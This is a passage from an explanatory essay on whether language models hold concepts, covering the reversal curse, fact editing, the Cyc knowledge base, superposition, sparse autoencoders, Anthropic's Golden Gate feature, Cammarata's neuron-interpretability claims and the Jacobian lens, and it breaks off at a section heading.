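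Multiple-choice results don't show that a model stores a fact as a single representation it can use in both directions. A model that can only get from directors to films can still answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" when given four names, by checking which one leads to the film. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It examines models whose training had largely fixed the reversal curse, the failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one learned, and finds little sign of a single representation of each fact. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

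People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, so the smaller gap in GPT-5 is weak evidence against its having concepts. The result with invented celebrities is stronger evidence, because someone with a concept of Daphne Barrington can think of her as the film's director whether they start from her name or from the film.

### Changing a fact

If a knowledge base works out a landmark's country from its city, and an engineer changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, the program will conclude that the tower is in Italy. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to make the same change in a language model. They scrambled the activations for a name until the model got the fact wrong, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The MLPs in the middle layers were especially important at the last token of the name.

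They then changed the weights of one of these MLPs. Let *a* be the list of numbers σ(*k<sub>j</sub>* · *x*) when the model processes "Eiffel Tower", and let *W* be the grid whose columns are the values, so that the MLP adds *Wa*. To make it add a new vector *v*\* that leads to "Rome", a simplified version of the edit is

*W* → *W* + (*v*\* − *Wa*) *a*<sup>T</sup> / (*a* · *a*)

Multiplying the new grid by *a* gives exactly *v*\*. But the output for any other name, with numbers *b*, changes by (*v*\* − *Wa*) times (*a* · *b*) / (*a* · *a*). Suppose *a* is (1, 1, 0), the Louvre's numbers are (1, 0, 1) and Big Ben's are (0, 0, 1). Then the Louvre's output gets half of the change towards Rome, and Big Ben's gets none. The real method includes a correction that limits this kind of damage but can't remove it entirely when names share neurons.

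Budding (2025) reports in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model wrote that the route to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate.

In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several methods for changing facts stored in language models and found that they often failed to update other facts implied by the edited one. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could usually repeat a new fact but did very badly on questions that required combining it with another.

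Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers could work as well as editing the layers where Meng's method located the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step the model needs to recall the fact, and that the fact isn't necessarily stored there.

A knowledge base can hold redundant copies too. Cyc, a hand-built store of common sense, saves some of its conclusions in advance so it can look them up quickly. But engineers can write a program that records which conclusions depend on which entries and updates them together. We have no such record for a language model. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still places it in France, its new "belief" has little of the inferential role that many theories require of a concept.

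### Not knowing, and giving a source

A program that finds no sport linked to Michael Batkin in a knowledge base can report that the sport is unknown. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended on the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked it as a chatbot, it replied with an apology, saying it couldn't find a record of him.

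The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks Claude a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress these features, so Claude answers. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The features they found explain only part of this behaviour. The changes had to be large to have an effect, and turning up the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

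This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer. A knowledge base could also contain a false entry about Karpathy, but its program wouldn't treat an entry for him as evidence that the database included his papers.

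The program can also show where its answer came from. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus, gives an example. Cyc can conclude that someone watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. Its premises include that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment and that people smile when they are happy. Cyc can list every premise it used and the source of each.

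When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a medical claim, it cited a nonexistent article in a real journal. A knowledge base can store a source with each fact, but training adjusts the same weights on a vast number of texts and keeps no record of which facts came from which text. Tracing the features behind an answer can show how the model produced it, but not where it learned the facts. An assistant with a search engine can cite the pages it finds, but those citations don't show where the information in its weights came from.

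Being able to name the source of a fact matters for trust but has little to do with having a concept. Most people have the concept of a bird but couldn't say where they learned that penguins are birds.

### The cost of writing facts down

These advantages require a lot of work. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it took about 2,000 person-years over four decades to write Cyc's tens of millions of statements and rules. Cyc's staff studied ordinary sentences to find the knowledge that writers take for granted. To understand "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then recorded related facts, such as that a horse has only one head, that it keeps the same one for life and that two horses don't share one. Where possible they wrote a more general rule, such as that animals have heads, and then had to allow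 for exceptions.

Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. A symbolic program can't draw a conclusion if nobody has entered the premises, whereas a language model usually gives an answer, right or wrong. Long chains of rules are also unreliable because most of the rules have exceptions. If each of ten independent steps is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

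Speed is another problem, because a logic expressive enough for everything people say is very slow to reason with. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one that balances chemical equations. It once had a general program as a last resort, but Lenat's team switched it off after noticing that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that Cyc has had a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it, possibly because it is a closed system.

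### Joining the two

Lenat and Marcus propose combining language models with symbolic systems like Cyc, so that each makes up for what the other lacks. The symbolic system could check a language model's claims and supply a chain of reasons for the ones it can support. It could also generate training data made up of millions of obvious truths that writers rarely state, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model could translate ordinary text into Cyc's formal language, which would reduce the work of writing entries by hand.

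They describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that worked partly in this way, but used statistics instead of a language model. Statistical analysis found many links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc then looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. Some chains led to further predictions, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which the researchers could check against patients' records.

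The weak point is translation into the knowledge base's formal language. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date into Cyc's language. The result looked right at a glance, but it represented the date as touching the object. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but a checker can only check the statement it receives, so if the translation is wrong, flawless reasoning can still be about a different statement from the one intended.

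A system that joined a language model to a knowledge base would have much of what people expect of concepts, including free combination, reliable inference and the ability to recognise things in ordinary language. But that wouldn't show that the language model had concepts by itself, just as consulting an encyclopedia doesn't mean a person knows what is in it. Joining the two also wouldn't solve the grounding problem, which Cyc's symbols have too.

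### Tacit knowledge

Budding argues that a model can have knowledge of its own without anything like Cyc's entries. In a knowledge base, knowledge is explicit, since an engineer can read the statement that Paris is the capital of France. At the other extreme, a system may merely *conform* to a rule, meaning only that its answers fit the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform to a rule about ears and also to one about pupils. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, which lies between the two: an internal structure causes the right behaviour although the rule isn't written down anywhere.

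Davies set three constraints, which Budding applies to questions about where the Eiffel Tower is:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for things. Words do so by convention.
- *Causal systematicity*: a common internal cause leads from all the different ways of asking about the tower to "Paris". A system that had memorised each question separately would fail this constraint.
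- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with similar meanings share some property that makes the system process them in the same way.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the last constraint, because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the vectors only need to be close together. Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng's edits. An edit made with one wording usually changed the answers to paraphrases too, which should not happen if each wording had its own memorised answer.

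This is good evidence that the model doesn't memorise facts sentence by sentence, though Budding calls it preliminary. The edits didn't always generalise, and they were made to GPT-J, an early model. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found also make it less likely that each fact has a single common cause. Budding allows for this, because a common cause could be spread over several layers. The reversal results show a clearer limit. If a model stores the two directions separately, it may have tacit knowledge that leads from a director to her film but none that leads from the film to her.

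Tacit knowledge also doesn't require concepts. English speakers follow grammatical rules they couldn't state, and can do so without the concept of a subject or a verb. Similarly, a model might connect "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris" in every paraphrase without having a concept of either. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to anything stronger. Claude's "Texas" features are a better candidate for part of a concept than an edited fact that changes only the answers to paraphrases, because Claude used the features as an intermediate step towards a different fact.

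## Inventories of features and neurons, and what their labels show

A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for. Claude's "Texas" features came instead from an inventory of 30 million features that a second network learned without labels. Such an inventory is the closest thing a language model has to a knowledge base's list of symbols. An engineer names each symbol when writing a knowledge base, but the features come without names, so someone has to work out what they respond to.

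The obvious inventory is a list of the model's neurons. Each neuron in an MLP has its own key and value, so each could represent one concept, such as penguins or bridges. Researchers found some neurons that do, but a great many seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

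### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In September 2022, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a study of superposition in networks small enough to analyze exactly.

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to keep track of three features: penguins, bridges and taxes. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120° between any two:

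- penguins: (1, 0)
- bridges: (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxes: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction. If a text is only about penguins, the activations are (1, 0). The result for penguins is 1, and the result for bridges is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The text has nothing to do with bridges, so the −0.5 is an error, called interference.

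| Active features | Activations | Reading for penguins | Reading for bridges | Reading for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penguins and bridges | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces every negative reading with zero, as many networks do, the interference disappears when only one feature is active, and all three readings are correct. With two active, only the correct pair has positive readings, but each is 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

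This arrangement works best when the features rarely occur together. If each is active in 1 text out of 100, independently of the others, two or more will be active together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic's small networks followed a similar pattern, representing extra features when the features were rare and dropping some when they were common. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to one another, so the interference between any two can be far smaller than 0.5.

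In this example, neither neuron stands for a single feature. The first neuron's value goes up for penguins and down for both bridges and taxes. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition. Suppose there are only two features, with penguins along (0.71, 0.71) and bridges along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The network has enough room for both features but hasn't lined them up with its neurons.

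### A second network to sort the activations

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations *x*, describes it with a few active units out of a very large set, and tries to rebuild *x* from that description:

*f* = ReLU(*W<sub>e</sub>* *x* + *b<sub>e</sub>*)

*x̂* = *W<sub>d</sub>* *f* + *b<sub>d</sub>*

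ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of one dictionary feature, and the matching column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is its direction, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of directions. The grids *W<sub>e</sub>* and *W<sub>d</sub>* and the constants *b<sub>e</sub>* and *b<sub>d</sub>* all come from training, which lowers the loss

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>*

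The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives shorter descriptions that leave more out. They also hold the columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the second penalty without reducing the number of active features, by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

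The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that a short description of the activations will also be understandable to people, and this seemed to work in 2023, when Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A person graded how well he could interpret each neuron and feature he was shown, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

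### The Golden Gate Bridge

In May 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, producing dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text.

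To measure how specific the feature was, the researchers sampled passages across the range of its activations and had another Claude model grade how well each one fitted the description. When the feature was strongly active, the passage was nearly always about the bridge. Passages with weaker activations were more loosely related to it. The grades measure whether the bridge is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active every time someone mentions the bridge, which is harder to check.

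The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature turned up. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) reports that this version mentioned the bridge whatever it was asked.

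This is good evidence that Claude's later layers can read the feature and that its effect on the output fits its label, which is much of what the use condition requires. It is weaker evidence about what Claude does normally, since no ordinary text would drive the feature to ten times its maximum. The reply about Claude's physical form is also odd if the feature is a concept of the bridge, because constantly thinking about a bridge wouldn't lead a person to conclude that he was one. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that mapping a model's representations is not enough to explain all its computations.

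### Whose features are they?

A dictionary feature is first of all a feature of the autoencoder. Researchers have to show that it is also a feature of the model, and since 2023 they have found several reasons for doubt.

A feature can split into several when researchers use a larger dictionary. In a small dictionary, Anthropic found a single feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, each for a different sort of base64 text. The larger dictionary may just show finer detail that was in the model all along. But there is no obvious point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary, so the number of "concepts" in the inventory depends partly on the size researchers chose.

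Features can also absorb one another. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a feature which seemed to mean "starts with S" was silent on certain words that start with S, such as "short". Another feature, specific to that word, had taken over the job. The loss itself encourages this. Suppose that a model encodes "bird" along a direction *b* and whatever is special to penguins along a direction *p*, at right angles to *b*, so that the activations for a penguin are *b* + *p*. An autoencoder can rebuild them in two ways:

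- A "bird" feature and a "penguin" feature are both active with a strength of 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- A single "penguin" feature points along *b* + *p*. To cover the same distance it needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "bird" feature then responds to canaries and robins but not to penguins. The model's activations for a penguin still include *b*, and a probe would find it there, but a researcher who relied only on the inventory would conclude that the model doesn't treat penguins as birds.

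A third problem is that the inventory changes from one run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them appeared in both runs. The rest might still be real if each run samples a different part of a much larger set, but a feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the model.

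Researchers have also run the method on transformers with random weights. When they labelled the resulting features automatically, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. The usual scores therefore fail a test similar to Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes. This is probably because text is already highly structured before any model processes it. Every "penguin" token starts with the same embedding, and a random network scrambles that vector in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can still pick it out. The researchers accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but they object that an average interpretability score can't show which ones.

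The autoencoder also leaves out some of the information in *x*. If *x̂* captured everything, replacing *x* with it would not make the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. That was a rough extrapolation in a forum comment, and autoencoders have since improved. Still, the figures that researchers usually report make the damage look much smaller.

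Finally, dictionary features have done poorly against simpler tools at classification. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared them with ordinary probes on 113 tasks, including some with very few examples or with wrong labels, where a ready-made set of clean features ought to help most. The dictionary features did better on some tasks, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested both approaches at detecting harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't seen in training, where classifiers that used a few dictionary features did distinctly worse. The team gave work on dictionary features a lower priority afterwards.

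These doubts don't invalidate the experiments with Claude's "Texas" features, because Lindsey and colleagues checked those features by altering Claude itself. Some entries in a flawed inventory can still be right. But the doubts do mean that a list of millions of features can't be read as a list of a model's concepts.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can label 34 million features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. A team at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023 for neurons. A program collects the passages where a neuron is most active, and a language model reads them and writes a short description. Another model, given the description but not the activations, predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

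Labelling this way now costs a few cents per neuron, and anyone can browse the results. On the website Neuronpedia, one feature has the label "references to neurons in brain-related contexts". It is active on about 1 token in 3,000 and makes words such as "neurons", "hippocampus" and "dopamine" more probable. It also makes words such as "weather", "aid" and "Carnival" less probable, which the label doesn't explain. For another feature, GPT-4o mini wrote a label about first-person plural pronouns, but the label has no score. The site also identifies this feature by a number, 43518, which is closer to the neutral names that Drew McDermott recommended.

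The main weakness is that the labelling model receives only the cases where the neuron is most active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens in a collection of texts, and the 20 strongest cases are all about penguins. The model will write "penguins", even if thousands of weaker cases are about seals, icebergs or something else. The label may also change if the 20 cases come from a different collection, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT in 2021. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single description written in one pass can't adequately describe neurons that respond to several distinct concepts, so they have several AI agents work on each neuron.

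A bad label can still score well. In a common test, a judge gets the label and decides which of several passages activate the neuron. Suppose the neuron responds only to penguins but its label is "birds". If half the passages activate it and the other half are random text, the judge will sort nearly all of them correctly, because few random passages mention birds. The test would expose the mistake only if it included passages about other birds, such as robins or canaries.

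Most labels also describe only the inputs that activate a feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that a feature can be active without affecting the model's output, and that a standard description won't reveal this. They found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network are a better guide to whether amplifying it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like remarks at a lab meeting, so the finding is provisional. Even without it, a label that fits a feature's inputs is evidence only for the information condition.

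### The cat and car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field, himself included, had misread its best-known evidence for superposition, and that researchers could have gone on studying neurons directly. He had helped make polysemantic neurons famous, and now works at Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models.

Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the cat and car neuron and saw a V shape in all of them. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron seems to pass new tests of this explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool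 tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V shape is a less obvious explanation for the cat legs in the original description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

The other classic example was a circuit in the same network, in which a car neuron feeds into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought this was superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another.

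Almost nobody could interpret the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames faults in its design, which later architectures happened to fix. When he trained a version with those improvements, at the same size and on the same images, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were a response to lack of space, the small ones should have mixed unrelated things together. This is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, though it comes from image classifiers, which have far fewer things to represent than a language model.

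A neuron in a recent language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used a different model and a different measure, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The increase therefore can't all be due to better models, but finding one main meaning is still a more lenient standard than predicting a neuron's activations from a description.

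Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a larger model, responded to "pr", some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

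Such histories explain why two things share a neuron, but the two things are still different. If a neuron is active for "do it yourself" and also for an unrelated word containing "iy", a later layer that takes input only from that neuron can't distinguish a reference to home repairs from a spelling pattern.

### Switching neurons off and predicting them

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a group at Goodfire that includes Cammarata, tested more of it in the technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks.

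First they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those networks to zero, at every token. The model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would rise to 2.058, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each correct token by about 0.94. This makes it less of a problem when a label fits only a neuron's strongest activations, since the weak ones seem to have little effect on the output. But an average over ordinary text could hide a large effect on a few rare inputs, and Bushnaq had warned that small rises in loss matter more when the loss is already low.

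Then they traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by the job they do. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "Tornado", perhaps because both words end in the same three letters.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because an overly broad description, such as "birds" for a penguin neuron, would also pass. In a harder test, called simulation, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that the judge had guessed from the description, token by token.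 For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be very hard to do if their descriptions of those neurons were wrong.

All of these figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the first test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of models without separate experts, larger models need to keep a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rises, because the networks grow faster than the share falls, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Following a single prediction therefore means examining more neurons in a larger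 model, even though they make up a smaller proportion of the network. The study is an unreviewed, pseudonymous forum post, though its method is simple enough for others to check.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to many things might still have only one effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's programme for research fellows. They examined each neuron's value, which is the fixed vector it adds to the activations. To interpret these vectors they used the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector in the middle of a model into the words it tends to lead to.

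Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more probable. It looks highly polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

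They also switched neurons off to find where a model stores facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which agrees with the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found. But the neurons involved generally stood for something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, without any training. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionary features had the same limitation. A classifier can combine everything the model encodes about a concept, so a readable unit isn't necessarily the best way to detect it.

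Some of the evidence for neurons comes from outside company research. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those of a sparse autoencoder. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet may have faults like those Cammarata found in InceptionV1, but confirming this would require retraining it.

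### How many things is one thing?

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a neuron with one meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does may leave something out, and that neurons work in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

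Cammarata largely accepts the point about counting. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what one views as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active for other voyages and for the steam engines of the period, which could count as one subject with loose associations or as three subjects. He doesn't think the choice matters much, and he may be right for an engineer who wants to find her way around a network. But it matters for the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because an ingenious observer can find a common theme in almost any list. The V shape is convincing because it predicted how the neuron would respond to new images. Without a test like that, a finding of "one main job" may partly reflect the labeler's skill at finding themes.

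The figures also differ in what they count. Cammarata's 90% is a judgment about the poles of neurons, Tigges's modes are groups of activations with the same causal role, and Shone and Dunlap's 1% concerns what a neuron adds in a sampled case. They point the same way but agree less closely than they seem to. All three appeared without peer review. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea that models are readable, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. That interest isn't tied to neurons in particular, since until early 2026 Goodfire offered a tool built on dictionary features, which its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now marks as discontinued.

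Whether features or neurons are the better unit matters little to the question of whether models represent things. Claude's "Texas" features came from a dictionary, and the ICML paper found small sets of neurons that also map a city to its state. Altering those neurons also changed the answer. The two inventories divide the network differently, but both contain the intermediate step, and in both cases the model used it.

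The two views differ on where a concept would be and how finely the model divides things up. If Cammarata is right, a model's concept of penguins might involve a modest number of neurons, each with a function that someone could describe. If superposition is right, it would be a direction across a great many neurons, none of which has much to do with penguins. On either view, the model's divisions may differ from ours. Cammarata describes a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version, a category nobody would have thought to enter in Cyc. The neuron for "John" groups an apostle with a piece of software because they share a name. A knowledge base would give them separate symbols, and a person who knew about both would also tell them apart. If Llama does too, it must use other neurons, and a concept of the apostle would have to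 include those.

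## Whether one internal representation serves many tasks and languages

Someone who has a concept of the apostle John can use it to wonder where he was born, whether he wrote a Gospel or whether he could swim, and can do so in any language they speak. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans made this flexibility a condition of having a concept, now known as the Generality Constraint. A person who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they can think about, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* they can think about. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, which would cover the thought that John is a prime number. Systematicity, a closely related idea, is a general fact about minds, whereas Evans's test applies to individual concepts.

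A model's answers alone can't show whether it uses one representation of a concept across many tasks. Suppose a model correctly answers four questions about each of 20 countries. It might have one representation for each country and one procedure for each question, which makes 24 parts, or it might have 80 memorised answers. Its answers would be correct either way. But Evans thought that someone who thinks that France is large and that France is old uses the same ability to think about France both times. To test whether a network does something similar, researchers can find the internal state that seems to stand for France, replace it with the state for another country, and check whether all four answers change to match. They can also ask the same question in several languages and check whether the answers all depend on the same internal state.

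### One idea in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in their Dallas example, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites were active, and together they promoted features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the question and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

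The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Claude gave a word that means "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. Claude therefore seems to combine an idea, an operation and a language, and to use much the same idea and operation in all three languages.

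Only some features are shared between languages. Features near the model's input and output are more specific to one language than those in the middle. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so sharing may depend on model size. The shared features were also connected more directly to English output than to output in other languages.

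In 2024, Clément Dumas and colleagues separated concepts from languages in a model translating single words. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. By choosing which activations to copy, they could change either the concept or the language of the answer without changing the other. They also averaged a concept's activations over several languages and put the average into the model. This improved the translations, whereas averaging should have blurred the concept if the model had an unrelated representation of it for each language. Single words such as "lemon" are an easy case, though, because they have close equivalents in most languages.

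### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether one internal state serves many tasks. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and began by looking for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the activations *x* at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the activations at the last layer, *y*, for the current token and every later one. The Jacobian is a grid of numbers that describes how much each number in *y* changes for a small change in each number in *x*. The researchers averaged this grid over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

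*J* = average of ∂*y* / ∂*x*

They then multiplied by *U*, the grid that the model itself uses to turn its last activations into a score for every token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives

scores = *U J x*

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that *x* tends to lead to. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in *UJ*, called its lens vector, which is a direction in activation space.

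Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect in one sentence. Suppose a small change raises the score for "eight" by 2 in a sentence about spiders' legs but has no effect on it in 99 other contexts. The average effect on "eight" is only 0.02. If the same change raises the score for "spider" by 1 in half of the contexts, the average effect is 0.5, so "spider" ranks far above "eight". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *U* directly to *x*. It works well near the end of a model but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier layers.

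A model has more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors could reproduce almost any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the set of points that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from just over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end.

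### Replacing France with China

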